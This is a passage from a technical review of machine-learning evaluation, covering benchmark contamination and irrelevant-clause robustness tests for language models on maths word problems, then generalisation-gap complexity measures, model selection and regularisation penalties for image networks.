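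Much of that decline could be sampling noise, because an accuracy of 80% on only 100 original questions has a margin of error of about 8 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) re-analysed the results and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the rewrites, and one did significantly better. Tests on groups of seven largely unrelated models gave weak evidence of a general decline.

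The rewrites were also harder. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, including 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't reproduce the original. The re-analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, would do all the arithmetic correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That is a drop of 4.5 points from arithmetic alone, compared with the model's actual decline of 5.9 points over all 100 templates.

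Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the models. They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

The original toy question has a γ of 5.1, and a rewrite with 300 toys, 60 blocks, 50 stuffed animals and 40 rings has a γ of 7.6. The statistical model also included a separate difficulty for each template and treated its 50 rewrites as related, because 5,000 questions from 100 templates contain much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones.

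Eight of the 20 models had a significant decline. After adjusting for γ, four of the eight declines were no longer significant, although with only 100 original questions, a real but small decline could easily fail to reach significance.

Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short program for each question and ran the programs, so the models no longer had to do the arithmetic. This removed the effect of large numbers. Phi-2's decline persisted when the researchers only reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused it. The researchers found no explanation for the declines of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B except patterns learned from the training data. All these models have fewer than 30 billion weights and are now old.

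### Rewrites on newer models

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also wrote a new kind of variant, which changes the story but keeps the numbers and the answer. For example, a question about a spreading plague becomes one about a spreading rumour. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original GSM8K questions.

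| Model | Reworded only | New names and numbers | New story, same numbers | New names, numbers and story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |
| o3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −3.4 | −6.8 | −9.7 |

Changing only the names and numbers lowered these models' scores by between 1 and 3.5 points. Larger numbers may again explain some of that drop. But the templates had been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on the rewritten questions too, which would hide some of the decline.

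The larger drops for new stories are harder to interpret because of how Singh and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each variant to three other models and, when all three solved it, kept it only if its similarity to the original was within a certain range. The remaining set therefore contains a larger share of questions that at least one model got wrong, which would lower accuracy even for a model that had memorised nothing. Selecting the original questions in the same way would give a fairer comparison.

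Keeping the numbers the same prevents the arithmetic from becoming harder but weakens the test for memorisation, because a model that associates 62, 31, 8 and 9 with the answer 14 could still be right when the question is changed from toys to books.

### Writing new questions

Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind instead of rewriting old ones, or use questions that appeared after a model's training data ended. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an early result in which GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply on medium and hard competition problems published after its training cut-off.

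In 2026, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* tested whether newly generated multiple-choice questions avoid leakage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to reconstruct a wrong answer option, whose exact wording a model can't normally work out from the question. All three succeeded much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks. They still reconstructed some of the new options, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation. The experiment doesn't show how much memorisation raises accuracy on the older benchmarks.

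A model may score lower on a new set of questions because they are harder than the old ones. A control model that finished training before the old benchmark appeared can help estimate this effect. Suppose the control scores 86% on the old questions and 81% on the new ones, while the model under suspicion scores 92% and 84%. The control can't have memorised the old questions, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. That leaves about 3 points of the other model's 8-point drop to be explained by leakage or another cause. The estimate is rough, because harder questions may not affect both models equally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that audits record the time between a benchmark's release and a model's training cut-off. Auditors can also use this record to identify controls.

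### Adding an irrelevant clause

Rewritten questions mainly test for memorisation. To test for reliance on spurious features, researchers can add a detail that should not affect the answer. Most numbers in a school maths problem are needed to solve it, so a model can do well on ordinary tests by using every number it finds. If the problem includes an irrelevant number, a model that relies on this shortcut will use that number too and get the wrong answer.

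If accuracy is A on the original questions and A′ on the altered ones, the relative drop is

Δ = (A − A′)/A.

If accuracy falls from 92% to 81%, the relative drop Δ is 11/92, or 12.0%. The same 11-point fall from 50% to 39% gives a Δ of 22%. If the added detail never corrects a wrong answer, Δ is the share of originally correct answers that it makes wrong.

*GSM-Symbolic* introduces a test of this kind, called NoOp because the added clause requires no operation, and reports performance drops of up to 65%. Sampling noise can't explain these drops, because the re-analysis found a significant decline on NoOp for every model, although it found few on the rewrites.

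Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied the idea to 500 harder problems and called the result Math500-Noop. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds that a = 7 and b = −5, which has nothing to do with f.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Over 2,000 training steps, its relative drop fell from 39% to about 17%. They also trained two copies of the model's base version on the same data, one by reinforcement learning and the other by *distillation*, which means imitating a stronger model's written solutions. The distilled copy was more accurate on the original problems but less accurate on the altered ones, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would have picked the model more easily misled by irrelevant details.

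Fu and colleagues treat Δ as a measure of reliance on spurious features. However, they compared only the original and altered problems, so the drop could partly be due to the altered problems being longer or containing more numbers.

### Separating length, numbers and meaning

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, included controls for both. They added one of three clauses to GSM-Symbolic questions: a distracting clause, a neutral description containing the same numbers, or a neutral description without digits. They matched the length of the neutral descriptions to that of the distracting clause. The table shows the loss of accuracy from adding a clause, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step.

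| Model | Neutral clause, no digits | Neutral clause, same numbers | Distracting clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra length had almost no effect on accuracy. Extra numbers lowered it by a few points, but most of the loss came from the clause's meaning. Llama's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%, a relative drop of 18%. All versions used the same rewritten questions, so memorised answers to the originals can't explain the differences between them.

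Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the errors inside Llama. Doubling the output of 134 of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doing the same to a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the model corrected 19%. They conclude that the clause disrupts the model's choice of operations, not its reading of the question or its arithmetic.

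Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, do better but can still be misled. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to maths problems in Bangla. On one set, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights fell 40.7 points, from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, even though they used about five times as much text as standard models.

### When the added detail may be relevant

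A model may be right to use an added number in its calculation, because the added clause may be relevant to the question. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the NoOp test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original NoOp questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 945 questions. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then judged whether each clause was irrelevant.

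Only 117 clauses passed. One of these was about a discount for buying 50 or more items, which did not apply to the purchase in the question. A clause that failed was about a review that had changed three of a basketball player's 3-point baskets to 2-pointers, which could well alter the total.

With all 945 clauses, the models' accuracy dropped about as much as in the 2024 study, in which GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. With the 117 irrelevant ones, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses cause much of the apparent failure. It also affects how to read Qu and Gomes' result, because a careful reader who decided that an extra number mattered would include it in the calculation. Qu and Gomes checked a random sample of their questions to make sure that the clause left the answer unchanged, but they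 also selected clauses that were plausible enough to distract.

However, with 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of a few points. The audit may also have made the test too easy, because the clauses that GPT-5.5 most readily recognised as irrelevant may be the ones that other models find easiest to ignore. A second auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Agreement between the two was low, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero on the clauses Claude accepted.

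A developer could settle more of these cases by giving the altered questions to people who don't know the test's purpose. If they ignore a clause and the model doesn't, ambiguity probably doesn't explain the model's error. The developer can also tell the model that some information may be irrelevant. If the errors then disappear, the model can solve the problem and had probably misinterpreted the question. If the errors persist, and a neutral clause with the same numbers barely lowers accuracy, the model probably relies on the irrelevant detail.

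## Comparing and choosing models with these measures

A complexity score helps a developer choose among several trained networks, or several saved versions of one network, if it ranks them in roughly the order of their generalisation gaps. Researchers have published some very high correlations between scores and gaps, but a high correlation can depend on which networks they tested as well as on the score.

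### Ranking a pool of networks

The usual test of a score has four steps:

1. Train a pool of networks on the same data with different *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the network's width.
2. Keep the networks that fit the training data about equally well, because a network that has learned little can have a small gap for that reason alone.
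3. Compute each network's score without using test data, and measure its gap with fresh examples.
4. Compare the order of the scores with the order of the gaps.

Only the order matters for choosing a network, so many studies use Kendall's rank correlation instead of Pearson's. Let C be the number of pairs of networks in which the one with the higher score also has the larger gap, and D the number in which it has the smaller gap. If there are no ties,

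τ = (C − D)/(C + D).

### A correlation that comes from the learning rate

Suppose a developer trains four networks with two learning rates and two batch sizes:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Complexity | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | 1 | 6 |
| High | Large | 2 | 5 |
| Low | Small | 5 | 12 |
| Low | Large | 6 | 11 |

The Pearson correlation between complexity and the gap is 0.92, but at each learning rate, the more complex network has the smaller gap. A developer who picks the least complex network will get the right learning rate but the wrong batch size. The learning rate is a *confounder* because it affects both complexity and the gap, so the two are correlated even if neither influences the other.

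One remedy is to compare only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, as *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) proposed. For each hyperparameter, the method computes τ within every group of networks that share all the other settings, then averages over the groups. Averaging these results over all hyperparameters gives a single coefficient, Ψ. In the paper's experiments, a score that identified a network's depth perfectly and was random among networks of equal depth would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

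Another remedy is *partial correlation*, which predicts both the score and the outcome from the confounder and then correlates the prediction errors. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) applied it to 52 published ImageNet classifiers, using a score that estimates how many dimensions a network's final internal representation uses. The score's correlation with ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 after adjusting for the number of weights, so network size doesn't explain the correlation. Other differences between the classifiers, such as training method, still could.

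The invented pool gives very different results depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Result for the four networks |
|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation, all networks | 0.92 |
| Kendall's τ, all networks | 0.33 |
| τ when only the learning rate varies | 1 |
| τ when only the batch size varies | −1 |
| Ψ, the average of these two | 0 |
| Partial correlation, adjusted for the learning rate | −1 |

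*Conditional mutual information* asks how much a score adds to what the hyperparameters already reveal. Pick two networks at random. Let V_μ record which has the higher score, V_g which has the larger gap, and U the hyperparameters of both. Then

I(V_μ; V_g | U) = H(V_g | U) − H(V_g | V_μ, U),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The result is zero if the score is no help once U is known. The official score in the PGDL benchmark, on which Mouton and colleagues tested region counts, follows this idea.

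However, mutual information ignores direction. If U contains the learning rates of the invented networks, the only uncertainty left is about pairs that share a learning rate. The complexity score removes all of it because it always ranks these pairs in reverse. A consistently wrong score therefore gets the maximum value, so a developer should also check the sign of the rank correlation.

### The grids behind the strongest correlations

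Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for region counts, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.99 for effective degree. Both figures come from grids of 27 settings, nine at each of three learning rates. In such a grid, 243 of the 351 pairs of networks differ in learning rate.

Suppose that a lower learning rate always gave a larger gap, and that a score depended only on the learning rate. The score would order those 243 pairs correctly and the other 108 at random, for an average τ of 0.69. Its Pearson correlation could be higher. If differences between learning rates accounted for 95% of the variance in the gap, a score equal to the average gap at each learning rate would have a correlation of √0.95, or 0.97.

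Differences in learning rate may not fully explain the published correlations. With the ViT-Tiny image transformer, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate only tenfold instead of a hundredfold, and effective degree still had a correlation of 0.93. But they report only one correlation for each whole grid of settings, so it's unclear how well effective degree ranks networks with the same learning rate.

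Two other features of the ResNet18 grid make the task easier than a developer's. The weight decay was so weak that the 27 settings may amount to nine groups of three nearly identical settings. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the results for each setting over three training runs, which removes some of the random variation that a developer faces when choosing among individual networks.

The obvious check is to repeat the analysis within each learning rate, but that leaves nine networks per group. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. A convincing test needs more networks at each learning rate, with gaps as similar as those of the networks a developer would seriously consider.

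### Large comparisons from 2019 and 2020

Before these small-grid studies, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on a larger pool of models. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN's house numbers. They varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and training algorithm. They trained every network until its loss reached the same threshold.

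Measures related to sharpness did best overall. Many measures of weight size did badly, and some correlated with the generalization gap in the wrong direction. For example, one measure multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, and networks with a higher product tended to have a smaller gap.

In 2020, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited entrants to propose new measures, and this competition produced the PGDL benchmark. Its first two tasks had 96 and 54 networks, according to Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*. They describe the three winning entries:

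- One team measured how tightly a network's internal representations cluster by class.
- Another tested how well the network copes with altered copies of the data.
- A third built a graph from the internal representations and measured its properties.

None of the winners started from a theoretical bound on the generalisation gap. The test with altered copies is the only function-level diagnostic among them, since it needs only the network's outputs.

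An average over many comparisons can hide a consistent failure. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged each measure by its worst case. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and amounts of training data. They then sorted pairs of networks into *environments*, such as all pairs in which a particular hyperparameter changes from one given value to another. A measure's *robust error* is its highest error rate in any environment:

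robust error = max over environments e of P_e(the measure orders the pair wrongly).

A measure that is always right in 99 environments and always wrong in one has an average error of 1% and a robust error of 100%. In the invented pool, the complexity score is always wrong in the environment where the batch size changes at a high learning rate.

Over 1.6 million pairs, none of the 24 measures had a better robust error than a coin flip, and each was wrong every time in at least one environment. Robust error is a severe standard because it reflects the worst environment, which a developer may never meet. The breakdown by hyperparameter is more useful. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them predicted the effects of width and depth poorly. Norms of the weights, which did badly in Jiang and colleagues' averages, were the best measures when only the learning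 rate changed.

These comparisons came before effective degree and region counts, so those newer scores remain untested in this way. The older measures still have the same problem. *Position* (2025) compares a range of measures across three network designs and two datasets, and argues that many are fragile.

### Sharpness and complexity together

A single measure may fail because the gap depends on more than one property. One theoretical reason to combine sharpness with complexity is the PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a cloud Q of networks around the trained one. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − q,

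average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/q)) / 2m].

P is a probability distribution over networks, fixed before training, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from it, which is a form of complexity. The average training loss over Q stays low if changing the weights barely raises the loss, which is what low sharpness means.

In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested the 16 combinations of four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. They trained 48 to 60 networks in each of 12 settings, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. This left 24 to 58 networks per setting.

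They measured sharpness both for tiny weight changes and for large ones. The large version adds random noise to every weight in proportion to the weight's size:

S(σ) = E[L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w)] / σ²,

where L is the training loss and δ is standard Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.5, a typical weight changes by about half its size. For complexity, their most dependable measure was the *function norm*, the overall size of the centred logits on a fixed set of inputs.

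Cheng and colleagues kept the two scores separate and looked at pairs in which one network is both less sharp and less complex than the other. That network should have the smaller gap, and the *Pareto contradiction rate* is the share of such pairs in which it doesn't. The table compares this rate with the share of all pairs that each measure ranks incorrectly on its own.

| Networks | Sharpness, tiny changes | Sharpness, large changes | Function norm | Function norm and large-change sharpness | Pairs on which these two agree |
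|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 63% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% | 58% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 86% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 76% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 66% |

Sharpness measured with tiny changes predicts about as well as guessing in most rows and much worse for ViT. Sharpness measured with large changes is a far better predictor, except for the WideResNet without batch normalisation (layers that keep internal signals at a steady scale), where no combination did well.

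The last column follows from the three before it. When the two measures disagree about a pair, exactly one is wrong. When they agree, both are wrong in a share p of cases, the contradiction rate. If their separate error rates are e₁ and e₂ and they agree on a share A of all pairs, then e₁ + e₂ = (1 − A) + 2pA, so

A = (1 − e₁ − e₂)/(1 − 2p).

For ResNet18, the two measures disagree on 37% of pairs, but when they agree, their ranking is nearly always right. Following sharpness whenever they disagree is the same as using sharpness alone, which is wrong for 13.3% of all pairs. Agreement is therefore a good reason to trust a ranking, and a weighted sum of the measures might help when they disagree. For VGG13, a linear formula with both measures explained 97% of the variation in the gap, compared with 82% for sharpness alone and 30% for the function norm alone. Finding the weights requires networks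 whose gaps the developer already knows.

The function norm was particularly useful in pools that mixed different kinds of networks. Across 223 networks of six kinds, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, its contradiction rate with large-change sharpness was 2.7%, compared with 30.7% when the norm of the weights was used instead.

However, Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in loss instead of accuracy, which may favour the function norm. Scaling up the logits raises the function norm and, as in the earlier sigmoid example, increases the loss from confident mistakes without changing any prediction. Part of the function norm's success may therefore reflect overconfidence instead of additional errors. Their comparisons also varied all the hyperparameters at once, so the learning rate could still be a confounder.

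### Decision Pattern Shift

*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports correlations that look just as strong but concern a different question. The study examines the channels of a convolutional network, each of which detects some pattern across the image. A channel's contribution is its average activity multiplied by the sensitivity of a class's logit to that channel. The list of these contributions is the image's *decision pattern*.

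For a test image of class c, the *Decision Pattern Shift* is

DPS = 1 − cos(p, p̄),

where p is the image's pattern for class c and p̄ is the average pattern of the training images in that class. With two channels and an average pattern of (0.8, 0.6), a test image with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) has a shift of 0.04, and one with the pattern (0, 1) has a shift of 0.4.

Deng and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet networks on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and 50 classes of ImageNet. For each test image, they compared the shift with the image's loss minus the average training loss of its class. The correlation was at least 0.78 for every combination of network and dataset. The two quantities also followed a clear linear trend when averaged over classes and over whole datasets.

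Some of this correlation is built in, because the contributions add up to roughly the logit of the correct class, and a low logit for that class means a high loss. The method also needs the correct label of every test image, and with those labels a developer can compute the gap directly. Most of the correlations are across images or classes within one network. The comparison across datasets mixes different tasks and designs, so it doesn't show that a developer could use the shift to pick the best of several networks trained for the same task.

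The measure may be more useful for finding out where a network fails. One network had learned to rely on colour when classifying handwritten digits. When it was tested on digits whose colours no longer matched their labels, its shifts formed several separate peaks, apparently because each colour triggered its own decision pattern. Seeing those peaks required test images without the usual correlation between colour and label. Wrong training labels make the average patterns less dependable. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, mislabelling 20% of the training images lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.86.

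### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save a network repeatedly during training, and each saved version, or *checkpoint*, computes a different function. They typically choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out examples. Stopping training once that accuracy levels off can be a mistake if the network goes through *grokking*, in which it memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise.

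Zhang and colleagues tracked effective degree through such a run. They trained a two-layer transformer on 30% of the possible questions in division modulo 97, where a divided by b is the whole number c from 0 to 96 for which bc and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. Effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near when the validation loss dropped, and then fell. The solution that generalised was therefore simpler by this measure than the memorised one. The norm of the weights rose throughout, while the sharpness measures either fell early or fluctuated.

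A developer can use effective degree to choose a checkpoint by considering only those with high training accuracy and looking for a fall in the score after a peak. A low score alone isn't enough, because the score was also low early in the run, before the network had memorised its training examples. But the developer can recognise the peak only after it has passed, and the validation loss shows the transition at about the same time, so the score would be most useful when there is no validation data.

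The evidence also comes from only one small network on one task. Zhang and colleagues trained without weight decay, which would have limited the weights' growth, so the norm might not keep rising in other runs. In ordinary image training, Li and colleagues' average region count hardly changed while the gap almost tripled. A score that ranks finished networks well may therefore be a poor guide to when to stop training.

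### Networks that tie on accuracy

Even a perfect ranking by generalisation gap can't be used to tell which network relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many functions that perform equally well on ordinary test data but differ elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, for example, differed on sentences with subject and object swapped. Choosing between such models requires a measure other than average accuracy.

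Three hypothetical networks detect fractures. The type of scanner used agrees with the label in 95% of the validation X-rays and conflicts with it in the other 5%.

| Network | Accuracy, scanner agrees | Accuracy, scanner conflicts | Average accuracy | Predictions that change when the scanner is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 30% | 94.6% | 70% |
| B | 94% | 84% | 93.5% | 12% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 0% |

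A developer will choose A when selecting by average accuracy, B when selecting by worst-group accuracy, and C when selecting by lowest reliance. Reliance can't be the only criterion, because a network that gives every patient the same diagnosis has a reliance of zero.

The best choice depends on where the hospital will use the network. If accuracy within each group stays the same, B is more accurate overall than A when conflicting cases exceed about 7% of patients. If the scanner becomes unrelated to fractures, so that half of the cases conflict, A's accuracy falls to 64% and B's to 89%. C is never the best choice, since B is more accurate in both groups.

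Worst-group accuracy needs no edited images, but it is often measured on very few examples. With 50 conflicting X-rays, B's 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its lead over C's 80% could easily be due to chance. Choosing the highest scorer among many candidates also tends to overestimate its accuracy. If 20 networks all have a true accuracy of 80% on conflicting cases and make independent mistakes, the best of them will typically score about 90% on those 50 images, then about 80% on new ones.

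An intervention test can use every validation image because it edits each one to create the conflicting version, but its results are only as reliable as the edits.

When candidates are nearly tied on the usual test, a developer can avoid a known shortcut with very little loss of accuracy. Picking the BERT model with the best accuracy on swapped sentences would have lowered the usual test score by at most 1.2 points. The chosen model might still rely on a different shortcut, and the developer would need new swapped sentences to estimate its accuracy fairly.

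### A selection procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. Researchers have tested parts of it, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

1. Hold back two sets of fresh examples, one for choosing a network and one for a final check. List the spurious features that the network might use. Separate data for the final check is standard practice, while the list depends on knowing the field or on a search like UNMASK's.
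2. Discard the networks whose accuracy on the first set is clearly below the best. Keep any whose difference from the best is within the margin of error, since the shortcut may be what puts the leader ahead.
3. Change each suspected feature and count how many predictions change. Set a limit in advance, and discard the networks that exceed it. Intervention tests have exposed reliance in classifiers of X-rays, faces and text, but the studies of them diagnosed networks and didn't test this rule for choosing one.
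4. Compare the remaining networks on unedited examples in which the feature and the label conflict. This measures the errors directly, but small groups make the ranking unstable, as in the reproducibility study with two examples per minority group.
5. Use a complexity score only if the first set is too small to separate the remaining networks. Networks with the same training accuracy and the same true test accuracy have the same generalisation gap, so there is then nothing for the score to predict. Before relying on it, train a few dozen similar networks on a task with plenty of test data, and check that the score ranks them correctly at a fixed learning rate. Effective degree and foreign-class coverage have both ranked pools of finished networks well, but the ResNet18 gaps in the effective-degree study were far apart, and a tie-breaker has to separate networks that differ by only a few points.
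6. Measure the chosen network once on the second set, including the conflicting cases. If it does much worse than before, collect new examples before choosing again, because repeated choices would turn the final check into another selection set.

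## Using the measures as training penalties

Choosing among finished networks only helps if one of them is good. A developer can also change what training produces, by adding a measure of complexity or reliance to the loss:

L = L_task + λ·R.

L_task is the usual loss on the labelled examples, R is the measure, and the constant λ sets how much R counts. Training lowers the total loss L by following its derivatives with respect to the weights, so R must have useful derivatives. The region count doesn't, because it changes only in whole steps and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. R must also be quick to compute, since training recomputes it on every *minibatch*, the small group of examples behind each update. With batches of 256, training for 300 passes through CIFAR-10 takes nearly 60,000 updates. Finally, λ needs tuning, because the penalty has little effect if λ is too small, and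 if it is too large, training can lower L by making the network compute a nearly constant function that ignores the labels.

### The Jacobian penalty

The simplest choice for R is the squared Jacobian norm, averaged over the minibatch. A single backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs, so computing the exact norm takes one pass per output, or 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

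Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this cost with random projections. They draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C outputs, and differentiate the single number v·f(x). This gives vᵀJ in one pass, and

‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vᵀJ‖².

The formula holds because the product of two different entries of v averages zero, while the square of each entry averages 1/C. For example, suppose a network has two outputs whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4 and are perpendicular. A single random v gives an estimate between 18 and 32, and these estimates average to the correct value, 25. The errors largely cancel across a minibatch. With 100 images per batch, one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long on MNIST and up to twice as long with ResNet-18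 on CIFAR-10.

The penalty lowered the norm dramatically on MNIST but left accuracy almost unchanged:

| Training | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% ± 0.1 | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% ± 0.1 | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% ± 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% ± 0.0 | 1.1 |

At 98.9% accuracy, there was little overfitting left to remove. The clear benefit was that the penalised network withstood random noise and deliberately misleading changes better than the others. On USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 80.4% without the penalty and 81.3% with it, but the confidence intervals overlap. Weight decay did better, at 83.3%.

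The penalty can improve accuracy when training examples are scarce. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) trained a residual network on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. A randomly projected Jacobian penalty raised its accuracy from 55.63% to 59.24%, averaged over ten runs with standard deviations of 2.06 and 1.48 points. With the full training set and augmentation, the best of seven penalty strengths gave 93.74%, compared with 93.71% without a penalty, and the stronger settings lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points. A related penalty on the derivative of the loss reached 94.14%. Each of the full-training-set results comes from a single run.

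The penalty acts only at the training points, but in an experiment by Varga and colleagues it smoothed the learned function everywhere. They fitted a network to 100 noisy points from the curve sin(5x), and at the best λ the penalty cut the error about tenfold. The network could instead have become flat at the training points and jumped in between, like a staircase. It learned such a function when the researchers added a second copy of each point, slightly to the right and with the same target value, but not when it was trained on the original points alone. At the largest λ, the function became so flat that its error was about 120 times higher than with no penalty.

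### Differentiating the effective degree

The effective-degree penalty applies to the network's learned function between data points. For each minibatch, Zhang and colleagues draw pairs of examples, run the network on blends of each pair, fit a Chebyshev polynomial to the outputs and average the raw effective degrees.

Let y be the list of outputs at the sample points, T the table whose entries are T_k(t_i), and d the list of degrees (0, 1, …, K). The least-squares coefficients are c = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀy, so they depend linearly on the outputs. The effective degree is Σ k|c_k|, and the derivative of |c_k| is the sign of c_k, except at zero. Combining the two steps gives

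∂ED/∂y = T(TᵀT)⁻¹(sign(c) ⊙ d),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Backpropagation then carries this derivative from the outputs to the weights.

The inverse causes trouble when two random sample points fall very close together. Their rows in T are then almost identical, and a tiny difference between the outputs can produce enormous coefficients. Zhang and colleagues therefore solve

(TᵀT + εI)c = Tᵀy,

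where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This *damping* keeps the coefficients from growing too large.

A small case shows what the penalty does. Take three sample points, at the two ends and the middle of a path, and a fit of degree 2 or less. The effective degree works out as

ED = |y₃ − y₁|/2 + |y₂ − (y₁ + y₃)/2|.

The score is half the difference between the two end outputs plus the distance of the middle output from the straight line between them. If the outputs are probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Its derivatives with respect to the three outputs are −1, 1 and 0, so training to reduce the score lowers the middle output, as intended, but also raises the first. If the first example belongs to class 0, the task loss pushes that output down. The penalty and the task loss conflict most early in training, when the network has to move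 away from nearly constant predictions.

To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues replace the predictions at the two ends with the true labels before fitting. With labels of 0 and 1, the score becomes 0.5 + |y₂ − 0.5|, so the penalty affects only the middle prediction, y₂. In this small case, the score is lowest when y₂ lies on the straight line between the labels, which is also mixup's target. It's therefore worth checking how much of the benefit comes from the labels.

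### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods by training ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 three times with each. All runs used cropped and flipped images.

| Training | Test accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.80% ± 1.17 |
| Jacobian penalty | 87.81% ± 0.17 |
| Sharpness-aware training, ordinary or adaptive | 87.85% ± 1.27 or 1.24 |
| Mixup | 88.83% ± 1.48 |
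| Effective degree, without label replacement | 90.00% ± 0.60 |
| Effective degree, with label replacement | 90.82% ± 0.11 |

Most of the three-point gain remains without label replacement, so the method isn't just another form of mixup. The comparison gave the Jacobian penalty and sharpness-aware training an advantage, because the researchers chose the settings for those methods by test accuracy. However, they also developed their own method's settings on CIFAR-10, which makes this its most favourable test. The baseline was also weak for this dataset, since the residual network that Varga and colleagues used in 2017 reached 93.71% without any such penalty.

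On ImageNet, the penalty helped less when the training recipe was stronger. It raised the accuracy of a larger transformer, ViT-S/16, from 71.37% to 72.76% with an older recipe and from 74.42% to 75.01% with a stronger one. The standard deviations were below 0.2 points, so both gains are clear. The researchers left out mixup, which the stronger recipe normally includes, and the penalty might add less to the full recipe.

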